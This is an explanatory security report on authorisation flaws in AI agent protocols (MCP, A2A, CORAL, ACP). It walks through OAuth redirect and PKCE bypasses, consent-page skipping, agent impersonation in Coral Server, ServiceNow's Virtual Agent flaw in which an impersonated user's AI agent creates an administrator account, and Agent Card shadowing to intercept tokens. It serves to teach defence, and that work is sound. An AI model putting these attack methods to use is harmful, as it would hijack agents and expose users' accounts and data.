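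Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* requires clients to send the resource field, but acknowledges that the protection depends on the authorisation server supporting it. Some authorisation servers ignore the field. Zuplo, which sells API gateways, says these servers may instead set the token's audience to themselves or to a general company API. Zuplo's *Token audience validation failed* explains that a tool server that follows the rules must reject such a token, even though its issuer, signature and expiry time are valid. The right fix is to change how the authorisation server sets the audience, but a developer who sees a genuine token fail may be tempted to turn off the check instead.

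The FastMCP library had a fault of this kind in its OAuth proxy, which issues tokens to clients on behalf of a tool server. GitLab's *CVE-2025-69196* (2026) reports that the proxy did not respect the resource field and instead issued tokens for a base address that the developer had set at startup. If the shop had put both its tool servers behind such a proxy with one base address, a token that the clerk approved for customer records would have carried the same audience as a token for payments. The payments server could have checked the audience correctly and still accepted the token.

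The flaw affected every version before 2.14.2. It is rated medium severity, at 6.8 out of 10, because an attack could expose or change a great deal of data but would be complex and need some action by a user. The advisory reports that the flaw was discovered during testing and mentions no attacks.

In NVIDIA's toolkit, a developer who protects an A2A agent has to specify the accepted issuer and where to find its public keys, but the required scopes and expected audience are optional. The agent always checks a token's signature, issuer and expiry time, but checks its scopes and audience only if the developer has set them. A refund agent with just the two required settings would therefore accept the clerk's lunch token.

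The same page tells developers always to validate the audience. Software that required the setting would be safer, because tests that use the right token don't reveal when it is missing.

### Passing a token on

Tool servers often depend on another service. For example, the shop's customer-records server might get its data from a hosted customer-management system. The easiest way to log in there is to forward whatever token the records agent sent. This is called token passthrough, and MCP forbids it.

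Passthrough works only if one of the two systems skips the audience check, because the records server and the customer-management system should each reject a token that names the other. Once both accept the same token, a thief who finds it in the records server's logs can use it directly on the customer-management system. This bypasses any restrictions in the records server, such as hiding phone numbers or limiting the number of lookups.

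Forwarded tokens also cause problems in legitimate use. Zuplo points out that the service behind the tool server cannot determine whether a forwarded token came from the user or the server. TinyFish adds that rate limits and audit trails fail because nobody can trace which program was responsible for each step.

This problem appears in Nextcloud MCP Server, an MCP server for the file-sharing system Nextcloud. The project's own *ADR-005* lists the same risks and describes an optional mode in which the server exchanges the token it receives for a new one addressed to Nextcloud. That mode complies with MCP's rules but adds a delay, which helps explain why developers are drawn to passthrough.

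### Who holds the token

The measures described so far limit what a stolen bearer token can do, but a thief can still use it. A sender-constrained token works only with a secret key that the agent keeps, so someone who steals only the token can't use it.

In the OpenClaw theft, an audience check would not have helped, because the attacker used the gateway's token at the gateway. A short lifetime would have helped only a little, because a script can change the list of approved commands in seconds. A narrower scope would have blocked access to that list, though not to the gateway. If the token had worked only with a key that never left the owner's machine, the attacker could not have used it.

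Binding tokens to their holders is also useful when agents pass credentials to one another. Ghumare warns that if an orchestrator sends a sub-agent a credential in a message, every agent that handles the message can read it. A2A Protocol therefore recommends that credentials normally reach the sub-agent through a separate secure channel. If they must pass through other agents, they should be bound to the agent that requested them.

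### Does A2A limit its tokens?

Louck and colleagues argue that A2A does not enforce token expiry and that a single token can cover unrelated operations. Anbiaee and colleagues made the same two criticisms in February 2026, under almost the same headings. The second paper adds little independent support, because it takes its threats from earlier publications, including work by Louck and colleagues. Neither team tested A2A on these points. Louck and colleagues ran experiments on CORAL and a third protocol, ACP, but judged A2A from the literature.

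Both papers also came out before A2A's first stable version, in March 2026. The text of version 1.0 contains these rules:

| Subject | Rule in A2A 1.0 | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum life of an access token | None | None |
| Replacing credentials regularly | Credentials should change periodically | Recommended |
| Revocation | Agents should have a way to revoke credentials | Recommended |
| Checking authorisation | Agents must check it on every operation, under rules their owners choose | Required |
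| OAuth scopes | Agents may take them into account | Optional |

The criticism of token lifetime is still correct if it means that A2A sets no maximum, but that doesn't mean A2A tokens never expire. A2A does not issue tokens, and its May 2025 specification already left it to other systems to supply credentials. The authorisation server sets the expiry time, and the receiving agent's software checks it, as NVIDIA's always does. Louck and colleagues describe A2A's signed tokens as "short-lived" earlier in their paper. An operator can comply with the specification using tokens that last ten minutes or a year.

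The papers are partly right about scope, because A2A requires an authorisation check but doesn't require it to be strict. Anbiaee and colleagues also write that A2A tokens are "typically" too broad, but neither paper measured the tokens people actually use.

AGNTCY points out that an agent card can list the scopes each skill requires, but a request has no standard field for naming the skill, so the receiving agent has to work it out from the text of the message. The shop's refund agent might offer one skill for checking a refund's status and another for issuing refunds, each with its own scope. It would have to interpret the message to determine which scope to require. If a language model does the interpreting, an attacker can try to word the message so that the model picks the wrong skill.

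AGNTCY suggests an extension in which the caller names the operation. The receiving agent would use that name only to restrict the caller further, and would still check the work it was about to do. Otherwise a caller could gain permissions by claiming them. Nobody has registered such an extension yet. AGNTCY develops software that would benefit from one.

### Tasks that outlast their tokens

The usual objection to short token lifetimes is that agents do long jobs. Suppose the customer has to return the broken item from order 5120 before the shop pays the refund, and the parcel takes three days. A ten-minute token will expire long before the refund agent needs it, and the clerk may have gone home by then.

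Refresh tokens solve most of this problem. The refund agent keeps one while it waits and exchanges it for a new access token when the parcel arrives. The authorisation server can then check whether the clerk still works for the shop. A refresh token is also less exposed than an access token, because the agent sends it only to the authorisation server, never to a tool server.

The refresh token is still a long-lived secret, however. A thief can use it to keep obtaining new access tokens until it expires or the shop revokes it, so the L/2 calculation now applies to the refresh token's life. Many authorisation servers reduce this risk by making each refresh token work only once and issuing a replacement every time. If the thief uses the token first, the agent's next attempt to use it fails, and the server can cancel all the tokens that descend from it. But an agent waiting three days for a parcel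 may not make that attempt until the parcel arrives. The server can also cancel the tokens when there has been no theft, if the agent's connection drops before the replacement arrives and the agent tries the old token again.

The agent that reconciles accounts overnight doesn't need a refresh token, because it logs in with its own credentials. Those credentials are then the long-lived secret that the shop has to protect.

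A2A offers another way to handle long tasks. An agent that lacks permission for a step can pause the task and ask for authorisation, and each agent above it can pass the request up until it reaches a person. The refund agent could therefore hold no payment token while the parcel is in the post, and ask a clerk for one when the parcel arrives.

According to AGNTCY, the working draft of the A2A specification leaves the scope, lifetime and revocation of the credential the agent receives to the agent's developer, the issuer or an extension. The draft rules out assuming that one approval covers later messages in the same task, so a refund in two parts may need two approvals. The shop's authorisation server has to set the remaining limits, for example by issuing a token that lasts ten minutes and permits one refund of €80 on order 5120.

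## How attackers get valid tokens issued to them

Short lifetimes and narrow scopes limit what an attacker can do with a stolen token, but some attackers can get a valid token issued to them instead. For example, an attacker might start a login at the shop's authorisation server and get the clerk to complete it. The server then issues the attacker a token with the clerk's staff number as its subject, the payments server as its audience and permission to issue refunds. The payments server accepts the token because every field is correct.

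### Why MCP strains OAuth

In most uses of OAuth, a developer chooses which services a program will connect to and registers it with each one in advance. The service records the program's name and web address and gives it an identifier, called the client ID, often with a secret that works like a password. In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), according to the protocol's blog, users often choose the server by pasting its address into a client whose developer may never have heard of it. Developers can't register with every authorisation server in advance, so unknown clients need a way to register themselves.

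Giving each client a secret wouldn't help much, because many MCP clients are desktop applications, code editors or command-line tools, and anyone who downloads the program can extract a secret stored in it. All 119 servers that Zhou and colleagues tested in full worked with clients that can't reliably protect a secret.

Many tool servers are also clients of another service. *When MCP Meets OAuth*, by Obsidian Security, a company that protects business software, attributes this to companies' existing authorisation servers, most of which don't let unknown programs register because open registration invites spam and phishing. Only 27 of the 660 servers Obsidian tested allowed it. Many developers therefore build a second authorisation server into the tool server and let any MCP client register with it. The tool server then logs in to the existing authorisation server as a single client with a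 fixed ID.

The shop's customer-records server might do this in front of a hosted customer-management system. The clerk then goes through two linked logins, one that gives the records agent access to the records server and one that gives the records server access to the customer-management system. Of the 119 servers, 81 had a second login like this.

### What ties a login together

Four parts of the login are supposed to ensure that the token reaches the program the clerk meant to approve.

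| Part | How it works | What it ties together |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic client registration | A client sends its name and redirect address to the authorisation server and receives a client ID, with no person involved | The client ID and the addresses that may receive its codes |
| Redirect address | The browser goes there with the one-time code after the user approves | The code and the client it is for |
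| State value | The client puts a random value in its request and expects the same value in the reply | The reply and the browser session in which the login began |
| PKCE | The client proves that it holds a secret it created for this login | The code and the program that began the login |

PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange) uses a new secret for each login, because a desktop program can't keep a permanent one. The client generates a random string *v*, the verifier, and includes a challenge *c* = SHA-256(*v*) in its login request. SHA-256 is a hash function, so recovering *v* from *c* is practically impossible. The client later sends *v* along with the code, and the authorisation server hashes *v* and compares the result with *c*. A program that has seen the request and the code still can't get a token, because it doesn't have *v*. An older variant called "plain" sets *c* = *v*, which gives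 the secret to anyone who can read the request.

PKCE checks only that the program redeeming an authorisation code is the one that began the login. An attacker who began the login has the code verifier and so passes the check.

### Nine flaws

Zhou and colleagues connected to each of the 119 servers with an ordinary MCP client, recorded the traffic, and used a program to look for missing checks. Some flaws were visible in the traffic itself. To test for others, the program altered a request, for example by replacing the redirect address, and the researchers checked whether the server accepted it. They checked all 379 of the program's alerts by hand and discarded 54. In 43 of those, the program had stopped after five redirects and missed a later check.

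| Phase | Flaw | Servers affected, of 119 |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Any redirect address accepted from an anonymous client | 114 |
| Registration | Client IDs accepted that nobody has registered | 12 |
| Authorisation | Redirect address not shown on the consent page | 72 |
| Authorisation | Redirect address accepted that differs from the registered one (open redirect) | 28 |
| Authorisation | State value missing, fixed or predictable | 3 |
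| Token exchange | PKCE omitted or weakened | 81 |
| Token exchange | One-time code accepted more than once | 6 |
| Login to the further service | PKCE missing from the second login | 12 |
| Login to the further service | Tampered routing data accepted | 7 |

Many servers had flaws that made each other worse. At least 67 of the 119 servers must have both accepted any redirect address and left it off the consent page, because one of these flaws affected 114 servers and the other affected 72. On those 67 servers, an attacker could register their own address and the user would not see it.

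### Registration

One affected server let AI coding tools query a company's records of application errors. Anyone could register a client with it and specify any redirect address. An attacker could register a client with their own redirect address, receive a genuine client ID, and send a user a login link containing both. When the user logged in on the real page and approved the request, the authorisation server would send an authorisation code to the attacker. The attacker could then exchange the code for a token and act as that user. Zhou and colleagues reported the flaw, which is now CVE-2026-26390. Seven of the nine CVE numbers they obtained were for this kind of flaw.

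If the shop's authorisation server allowed open registration, an attacker could register a client named "Refund Agent" and send the clerk a login link. The redirect address would match the registered one exactly, because the attacker registered it. PKCE would succeed too, because the attacker began the login. Only the clerk could stop the attack, by noticing something wrong on the consent page.

On the 12 servers that accepted unregistered client IDs, an attacker could put a familiar application's ID in the link, and the consent page might then show misleading information about who was requesting access.

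### Authorisation and token exchange

In an open redirect, the attacker uses a real client's ID and changes only the address that receives the code. Of the 28 servers with this flaw, 15 accepted a completely different domain. The other 13 accepted smaller changes, such as a path that didn't exist, which are harder to exploit.

CVE-2025-69898 affected a tool server that could create, read, change and delete documents in a user's workspace. The server had an open redirect and did not require PKCE, so an attacker could change the redirect address in a login link, remove the PKCE challenge and wait for the user to approve. The authorisation code would then go to the attacker's address, and the attacker could exchange it for a token without a verifier.

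Requiring PKCE would probably not have prevented the attack that Zhou and colleagues describe. They are right that the missing PKCE lets their attacker exchange a stolen code for a token. But the attacker writes the link, so instead of removing the PKCE challenge, the attacker could replace it with one made from their own verifier. Checking the redirect address would have stopped both versions of the attack.

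PKCE matters more when the real client begins the login and the authorisation code leaks on its way back. A desktop client usually receives its code by listening on a localhost address, and another program on the same machine might intercept it. If the server allows logins without PKCE, or with the plain variant, that program may be able to redeem the code. An attacker who finds an old code in a log may also be able to redeem it if the server accepts codes more than once.

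The state value protects against an attacker who supplies the reply to a login instead of stealing it. If the clerk's client doesn't check that the reply belongs to a login it started, the attacker can connect the client to an account of the attacker's choosing. The clerk might then enter customer data into that account without noticing. Weak state values were the rarest of the nine flaws, found in three servers.

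Developers can inherit several of these faults from one library. *The MCP AuthN/Z Nightmare* (2026), by the security consultancy Doyensec, gives the example of workers-oauth-provider, which allowed attackers to bypass PKCE (CVE-2025-4144) and did not properly check redirect addresses (CVE-2025-4143).

### Login to the further service

While the clerk logs in to the customer-management system, the customer-records server must store which client started the process and where to send that client's code. Of the 81 servers with a second login, 40 put this routing data in the state value, which travels through the user's browser. If the server neither signs the data nor checks it afterwards, an attacker can replace the client's address with their own. The user then logs in normally, and the server sends the code to the attacker. Seven of the 40 accepted altered data, including one that managed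 database projects and queries.

The 12 servers that lacked PKCE in the second login required it in the first. Their login therefore looks protected to the MCP client, but PKCE does not protect an authorisation code intercepted between the further service and the tool server.

Another attack on the second login exploits consent that the user gave earlier. Suppose the clerk has already approved the customer-records server at the customer-management system, which remembers the decision. An attacker then registers a new client with the records server and sends the clerk a login link. When the clerk clicks it, the records server passes the clerk's browser to the customer-management system under its usual client ID. The system recognises the ID and doesn't ask for consent again, so the clerk may not have to do anything more. The records server then sends its own code to the attacker's client.

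The records server can prevent this by asking the clerk to approve each new client before it forwards the browser. The Model Context Protocol's security guidance requires this step, but Obsidian Security found a way to bypass it. The attacker opens the link first, approves the client in their own browser, and copies the next link, which leads directly to the further service. A victim who clicks that link never sees the consent page.

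To stop this, the tool server has to check that the browser returning from the further service is the one where the user approved the client. It can store the state value in a cookie and check that it matches the state value sent back when the browser returns. MCP's guidance forbids setting that cookie before the user approves, because the consent page would then be ineffective. An attacker who controls another subdomain of the same company may still be able to defeat the check by planting a cookie in the victim's browser. Browsers reject cookies planted this way if the cookie's name begins with `__Host-`.

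Obsidian Security found the flaw in the MCP server of Square, a payments company. The server's tools gave access to merchants' transaction histories and bank account details, and anyone who had previously approved the server could lose control of their account with one click. After an earlier report, Square had restricted redirect addresses, but only for newly registered clients, so clients that attackers had registered before the change still worked. Obsidian reported this and similar flaws in July and August 2025, and the vendors had fixed them by late September.

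The problem recurred in FastMCP, the library whose OAuth proxy also set the wrong audience. *CVE-2026-27124*, an entry from Croatia's national security response team, CERT.hr, reports that the proxy didn't properly check for the user's consent when GitHub returned an authorisation code. GitHub skips its own consent page for applications the user has approved before. FastMCP 3.2.0 fixed the proxy's check.

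### What the counts measure

The 119 servers are not a random sample. Of the 2,428 servers that used OAuth, Zhou and colleagues kept only the 1,118 that advertised open registration, because they couldn't automate tests of the others. They also left out servers they could not test, including 316 with strict company access controls. Those 316 may well have been more secure than those that remained.

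The most common flaw affected 96% of tested servers, but because of how those servers were selected, that figure is a poor guide to its share of all 2,428 OAuth servers. Only servers with open registration can accept an attacker's address through it, so at most 46% of the 2,428 could have had the flaw. The researchers confirmed it on 114, so the true share is between 4.7% and 46%.

Faulty OAuth is also common outside MCP. Earlier research cited by Zhou and colleagues found that 97 of 100 OAuth providers had left at least one threat unaddressed, and that PKCE could be bypassed at 43% of those that supported it. The corresponding figure for the tested MCP servers is 68%. The two samples differ too much to show that MCP made developers more careless, though open registration does give attackers an additional way in.

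The paper's counts for the nine flaws add up to 335, but it reports a total of 325. It also gives the share with weak PKCE as both 68.1% and 67.5%. Neither discrepancy is large enough to change which flaws are most common.

How serious it is for a server to accept any redirect address depends on what else the server does. A server that lets unknown clients register has to accept addresses it has never seen, unless it limits them to approved patterns. Tenable's *OAuth Dynamic Client Registration Permissive Redirect URI*, a check in a commercial security scanner, rates the fault "low". OSV's *CVE-2026-79786* (2026) rates the same fault "high", at 7.0 out of 10, in Coroot, a monitoring tool. The scanner's rating has to cover every kind of server, whereas the rating for Coroot reflects what an attacker could reach there.

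All the complete attacks that Zhou and colleagues describe need a user to click a link and finish a login. This makes them harder than calling one of the 40.55% of servers that require no authentication, but phishing attacks on the web succeed despite the same requirement. The researchers tested with their own accounts and did not take over anyone else's. They looked for flaws rather than signs of attacks, so their counts don't show how often anyone has exploited those flaws.

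### Replacing open registration

Because the shop knows its own agents, it can use the simplest fix, which is to register all three by hand and turn off open registration. An attacker then can't register a second "Refund Agent". Under Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026), a client that has credentials from advance registration should use them.

A public tool server can't do this without turning away unknown clients, but it can restrict the redirect addresses it accepts. Obsidian Security saw servers that allowed only localhost, addresses that open a particular desktop application, and approved domains. The restriction has to cover existing clients as well as new ones, as Square's first fix showed.

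MCP now recommends using a web address as the client ID. The address leads to a client metadata document, a short file published by the client's developer that gives the client's name and permitted redirect addresses. When a login begins, the authorisation server fetches the file, checks that the client ID in it exactly matches the file's address, and accepts only the redirect addresses listed. An attacker can't add a redirect address to the file without gaining control of the developer's website.

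With open registration, each copy of an application typically gets its own client ID, so an administrator may see hundreds of records for one program. A metadata document gives all copies the same ID, so the authorisation server doesn't need to store a new registration for each.

*Enable URL-based Client Registration using OAuth Client ID Metadata Documents* (Carleton and Parecki, 2025) proposed the change for MCP. Under the July 2026 rules, clients and authorisation servers SHOULD support metadata documents and MAY still offer the deprecated open registration for compatibility. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts MCP, says the standard is adopting a minimum of 12 months between deprecating a feature and removing it, so open registration will probably remain until at least July 2027. When the November 2025 revision was the newest, Obsidian found that only 3 of 78 MCP authorisation servers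 supported the documents.

An attacker can also publish a metadata document with an innocent-looking name and the attacker's own redirect address. The document proves that the client belongs to a domain, but not that the domain is trustworthy. Parad (2025), in *MCP DCR redirect urls as open redirectors*, a discussion on the OAuth working group's mailing list, doubted for a similar reason that the documents would prevent abuse. Parecki replied that the documents let an authorisation server decide which domains to trust. Both points hold, because the protection comes from that decision, which MCP leaves optional. If a server accepts documents from any domain, it still depends on the user to notice when the domain is wrong.

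Desktop clients are harder to protect because their documents often list a localhost address, where any program on the user's machine may be able to listen. As Carleton and Parecki acknowledge, a malicious program can use the genuine client's ID and receive the code at that address. The authorisation server still retrieves the genuine client's document, so the user sees the right name. The attacker must first get a program running on the user's machine, which is harder than sending a link.

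In one proposed defence, the client's maker would run a service that signs a short-lived statement for each genuine copy of the program, and the authorisation server would require that statement before issuing a token. This makes impersonation harder, but a malicious program could still try to obtain statements by relaying its requests through the maker's service.

The documents also work less well for clients without a stable public address, such as programs still in development, according to the draft internet standard behind them, *OAuth Client ID Metadata Document* (Parecki and Smith, 2026). Fetching the documents introduces a risk, because a stranger can give the authorisation server an address inside its own network. The server therefore has to block internal addresses before fetching anything.

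### Repairing the login

To prevent open redirects, the July 2026 rules require authorisation servers to accept a redirect address only if it exactly matches the registered one. Parecki and Smith make one exception, for the port number of a localhost address, because desktop programs often have to use whichever port is free. Exact matching would stop the attack in CVE-2025-69898 but not the one in CVE-2026-26390, where the attacker's address is the registered one.

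The Model Context Protocol (MCP) also requires clients to use PKCE, with SHA-256 whenever they can, and to refuse any authorisation server that doesn't advertise support for it. An attacker's link doesn't come from a client that follows these rules, so the authorisation server has to enforce PKCE too. MCP covers this indirectly by requiring authorisation servers to implement OAuth 2.1, which makes PKCE compulsory with narrow exceptions. Zhou and colleagues recommend that the server itself reject every login request that has no PKCE challenge or uses the plain variant.

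Clients in general SHOULD use state values, but MCP's security guidance requires them for a tool server that logs in to another service. Each login needs its own random value, which the server must store, accept only once and delete after a short time. The guidance suggests about ten minutes.

Storing the state value also protects the routing data. The shop's customer-records server could keep the records agent's redirect address in its own database and send only a random number through the clerk's browser. If an attacker changed the number, the server would find no matching login and refuse to continue. Zhou and colleagues recommend this repair for the seven servers that accepted tampered data.

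### What the clerk sees

The consent page is the last check when an attacker has registered a client properly, so it needs to show where the authorisation code will be sent. Under the July 2026 rules on metadata documents, authorisation servers MUST clearly display the redirect address's hostname and SHOULD add a warning if a client uses only localhost addresses. MCP's guidance requires tool servers with a second login to show the client's name, the permissions it requests and its redirect address on their own consent page.

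A clerk who reads the approval page can notice that "Refund Agent" sends its code to an unfamiliar website, but may stop reading if they approve several such pages a day. The address "localhost" also doesn't identify the program that will receive the code. The shop can make the decision easier by rejecting unfamiliar addresses before the page appears.

Users who refuse consent can still be sent to an attacker. Corgea's *n8n has Open Redirect in MCP OAuth Consent Flow* describes a flaw in n8n, a workflow automation tool. Anyone could register a client with any redirect address, and n8n sent users who clicked "Deny" to that address. The attacker received no consent but could show a fake login page to someone who had just left n8n's genuine page. n8n has fixed this. Under MCP's current rules, authorisation servers SHOULD redirect users automatically only to addresses they trust.

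## Credentials that are sent but never checked

An attacker can use a made-up credential if the server never checks it, without stealing one or tricking anyone into issuing one. A server can require a key in every message and still accept a false one, because requiring a field and checking its contents take separate pieces of code. When a message arrives, the server first parses it, confirming that the expected fields are there and hold the right type of data. If the message format makes the key compulsory, the parser rejects any message without one. Another step then has to compare the key with the one the server issued. If the developer leaves that step out, the server accepts any text in the key field.

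Suppose the shop's three agents exchange messages through a message server, and each agent sends its name and a key when it connects. The developer connects with the refund agent's real key, which works, then tries without a key and gets an error. Both results are correct, but neither shows whether the server compares the key with anything.

| Connection attempt | Server that only requires a key | Server that checks the key and its owner |
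|---|---|---|
| Refund agent's name and key | Accepts | Accepts |
| Refund agent's name, no key | Refuses | Refuses |
| Refund agent's name, made-up key | Accepts | Refuses |
| Refund agent's name, records agent's key | Accepts | Refuses |

This fault is harder to notice than that of a server that requires no credentials, because the documentation describes a key and every message contains one. An auditor who looks at the traffic sees what appears to be a login.

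### Two tests on Coral Server

Louck and colleagues found this fault in Coral Server, the official software for the CORAL protocol. Agents working on the same job share a session and exchange messages through the server. To receive messages, an agent opens an event stream, a connection that stays open so that the server can send them as they arrive. The agent identifies itself with a session identifier, a privacy key and its name. Coral Protocol's *Deploying Coral Server* shows that the program creating a session supplies a privacy key and a list of participating agents, so the server should have had the information to check the agent's key and name.

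The researchers ran the public version of the server with its default settings and one simple agent. They wrote a client that created sessions and then tried nine kinds of attack, 50 times each.

In one test, the client sent a valid session identifier and a wrong key, and the server opened the stream in all 50 trials. This is an authentication failure because the server never established that the client held the session's key.

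In another test, the client used an invented agent name, such as "spoofed-agent-X", that was not on the session's member list. The server accepted it in all 50 trials. This is an authorisation failure, because even a caller with a valid key has no right to read a session it doesn't belong to. The server logged the mismatch but left the connection open.

The 50 repetitions add little, because software that lacks a check will behave the same way every time. As the researchers say, one success is enough to prove the fault exists. The tests also don't show how an outsider would learn someone else's session identifier, because the client had created the sessions and already knew their identifiers.

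### Why a session identifier is not a secret

That last step may be easy. A session identifier directs messages to the right place, so programs copy it freely into logs, error reports and web addresses. Every agent in the session also needs it, and CoralOS, the project's later documentation, lists it among the values each agent receives at startup.

In the shop, the orchestrator, the refund agent and the records agent would all have the identifier, as would any contractor who can read the logs. The faults in Coral Server would let the contractor connect as an agent that doesn't exist. A long random identifier that everyone kept secret would keep out strangers, but the server still couldn't tell the session's agents apart.

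Anyone who opens the stream can read the session's messages. For the refund on order 5120, these might include the customer's name and address, the refund amount and the clerk's approval.

Coral Server rejected every forged or replayed message in the tests, because each message must carry an identifier tied to an open stream and the forged ones had none. But an attacker who opens a stream under an invented name to read messages might also obtain a valid identifier and use it to send them. Louck and colleagues suggest combining these steps as future work but did not try it, so their result shows only that the server rejects senders without a stream.

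Their test of session separation has the same limit. In 50 trials, personal data sent in one session never reached a client connected to another. But a client that knew the first session's identifier could have connected to that session.

### Has Coral fixed it?

Coral Server 1.1.0 appears to fix both faults. The public vulnerability catalogue gained three entries about the server on 10 March 2026, four months after the paper:

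- MITRE's *Coral Server has insufficient agent authentication in session communication channels* (2026) reports that an attacker who obtained or predicted a session identifier could impersonate an agent. This matches the test with the wrong key.
- MITRE's *Coral Server has insufficient validation of agent identity for SSE connections* (2026) reports that the server did not properly check whether a connecting agent belonged to the session. This matches the test with the invented name. The entry adds that an attacker could in theory inject messages as well as read them.
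- MITRE's *Session authentication bypass in Coral Server session creation endpoint* (2026) covers the creation of sessions without strong authentication. The researchers had opened 20 sessions in quick succession without meeting any limit.

None of the entries names the paper, so the match is based on their descriptions. All three give high severity scores (7.6, 8.6 and 8.8 out of 10) and list no known exploitation.

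According to CoralOS, the server now gives each agent its own random secret, which expires when the session ends. This is better than one key for the whole session, because the server can identify each connecting agent by its secret. But this is the developers' own account, and a written design did not prevent the original fault. Louck and colleagues published their attack client, so anyone can repeat the two tests on the new version.

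In May 2025 Coral Protocol described the server as early-stage and not ready for production, with connections over the internet still in development. Its deployment guide nevertheless included instructions for using the server in production.

### An email address as proof of identity

A server can also check one credential and accept the rest of the caller's identity without checking it. This happened at ServiceNow, whose cloud platform many large companies use for IT support and other internal requests. Employees can reach its chatbot, Virtual Agent, from outside programs such as Slack. In October 2025 the security company AppOmni found that a stranger could act as any user this way.

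ServiceNow's Virtual Agent used a fixed secret to identify which program had sent each outside message, then a linking rule to decide which user it came from. When ServiceNow added connections for outside AI agents, it gave them the same secret on every customer's system, so anyone who learned the secret from one customer could use it on any other customer's system where those connections were active. The linking rule for these connections required only an email address, with no password or second login step. ServiceNow checked the secret but did not check that the sender owned the email address.

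AppOmni considers that combination a fairly small risk by itself. An attacker could send support staff a message in an administrator's name, but the reply went to an address the attacker couldn't access. The greater risk came from the AI agents behind the chatbot, which the attacker could start with the impersonated user's permissions. The product included a sample agent that could create records in any database table. In AppOmni's demonstration, the agent created a new account and made it an administrator.

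Two existing safeguards did not help. ServiceNow's separate interface for A2A requests required a login, but it fed the same queue as Virtual Agent, so the attacker could avoid the login by using Virtual Agent. The sample agent asked for confirmation before each change. It sent the question to the impersonated user's conversation and accepted the answer from there, so the attacker could approve the change without seeing the question. If the shop asked a manager to confirm large refunds in the same chat where they were requested, its confirmations would be just as weak.

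ServiceNow fixed the flaw on 30 October 2025, a week after AppOmni reported it, by replacing the secrets and removing the sample agent. In an advisory quoted in TechRadar's *ServiceNow patches critical security flaw which could allow user impersonation*, the company confirmed that an unauthenticated user could impersonate another user and do whatever that user was entitled to do. It rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10. It updated most of the systems it hosts and sent patches to customers who run their own. The entry ServiceNow filed with MITRE, *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), appeared on 12 January 2026.

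AppOmni calls this the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found so far. The company sells a product for protecting ServiceNow's agents, so it has a reason to rate the flaw as severe, but its technical account matches ServiceNow's advisory on what an attacker could do. There is no sign that anyone exploited the flaw before the fix. GCVE's *CVE-2025-12420* includes an assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that lists exploitation as "none".

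AppOmni recommends that customers who build similar connections require a second login step when linking an outside person to an account. It warns that changing the setting is not enough, because the linking script must also contain the code that runs the check. If an administrator changed only the setting, the system would appear to require a second step but would not enforce it. AppOmni also advises companies to switch off unused agents, since an active agent could run even if nobody had made it available in any chat.

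### Signatures that nobody has to verify

A key shows who opened a connection, while a signature on each message can show who wrote it, even after it has passed through other programs. This only works if the recipient verifies the signature. The Agent Communication Protocol (ACP), which is merging with A2A, makes it optional to sign each part of a message and to verify those signatures.

Louck and colleagues simulated an ACP system in which agents book a holiday, and deliberately set it to verify signatures only in part. They supplied it with invented passport numbers and payment details. Across 50 trials, the system accepted altered and replayed messages, and the attacking client extracted passport numbers. In several trials, the client also impersonated an agent or took over a session.

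These results follow almost directly from the setup, since a program that doesn't verify a signature won't detect changes to the message. The simulation shows that a system can follow ACP's rules and still have this weakness, but it doesn't measure how many real systems have it. The paper describes partial verification as frequent in practice without giving a count. It first calls the problem a risk of misconfiguration, but later says that correct implementation could not fully resolve ACP's constraints. The experiment supports only the first conclusion, because it never tested ACP with full verification.

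Even fully verifying credentials would not stop every replay. If an attacker records the orchestrator's signed request to refund €80 and sends it again, the signature is still valid. The signed part of the message needs to include a value that changes each time, such as a number the refund agent will accept only once.

Developers can easily end up with signatures that nobody verifies. Coral Server signs the notices it sends to a company's own application, for instance when a session ends. CoralOS tells developers to always verify these signatures in production and gives the formula, but the sample code is missing, with only a note to add it later.

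Louck and colleagues rank A2A as the most exposed of their three protocols. They give one point for each confirmed weakness and half a point for each partial one, for totals of 12 for A2A, 9 for ACP and 7 for CORAL. All 12 of A2A's weaknesses count as "confirmed", although the researchers tested none of them. The ranking is therefore unsound, because it compares results from a reading of other papers, a simulation built to be weak and a test of real software. The researchers also write that A2A does not require session verification, but version 1.0 requires the receiving agent to authenticate every request. Only a test of a particular agent can show whether it does so.

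### Impostors at discovery

The faults in Coral Server let an outsider pose as the sender of messages, but an outsider can also pose as the recipient. In A2A, the orchestrator learns how to reach the refund agent from its Agent Card. According to the documentation of the agent framework AG2, someone who can alter or replace the card can send the caller to another machine, remove the login requirement, or list skills the agent doesn't have.

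Ghumare describes a variant called shadowing, in which the attacker copies a trusted card and changes only the address. The orchestrator would then send the refund request for order 5120 to the attacker, probably with a token. The attacker could pass everything on to the real refund agent, so the refund would go through and nobody would notice. As in the OpenClaw theft, an audience check might not stop the attacker from using the token where it was meant to be used.

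If the orchestrator fetches the card over HTTPS directly from the refund agent's own domain, an outsider on the network can't change it on the way. That protection ends when the card arrives. A signature stays with the card when a program stores it or a registry passes it on, so signatures are most useful for cards that come from a catalogue or a cache.

A2A Protocol describes how signing works in the current specification. The publisher puts the card into a standard form, with its fields in a fixed order and no unnecessary spaces, so that the same card always produces the same bytes. The publisher signs those bytes with a private key and attaches the signature and a header that identifies the key. The client rebuilds the standard form, obtains the public key and checks the signature. The check fails if anyone has changed even one character of the address.

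The weak point is how the client obtains the public key. The header may include a web address for it, so an attacker can sign a fake card with a new key and direct the client to the matching public key. As with token issuers, the client has to know beforehand which keys or key addresses belong to the shop. The specification allows clients to keep a list of trusted keys but doesn't require one.

| Question about the card | What a valid signature proves |
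|---|---|
| Has anyone changed it since the publisher signed it? | No one has |
| Did the shop publish it? | Yes, if the client already knew that the key was the shop's |
| Is it the latest version? | Nothing, because an old card stays valid as long as its key does |
| Does the agent do what the card describes? | Nothing |
| Is a request that reaches the agent genuine? | Nothing, because the signature covers the card and not the messages |

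Neither signing nor verification is required. Publishers MAY sign their cards, and clients SHOULD verify at least one signature before trusting a card. A client that accepts unsigned cards gains little from verifying signed ones, because an attacker who changes the address can also delete the signature.

The tools also arrived late. Ghumare dates the signature field to version 0.3 of A2A, in July 2025, but the project's Python library had no functions for signing and verifying cards until sokoliva (2025), one of its developers, contributed them that December. In AG2, a developer has to switch on signing and verification separately. API Evangelist's *The A2A Standard* (2026) found 65 organisations that publish an Agent Card, but a client following the standard can read the cards of only ten. A client that required valid signatures today could probably talk to few agents outside its own company.

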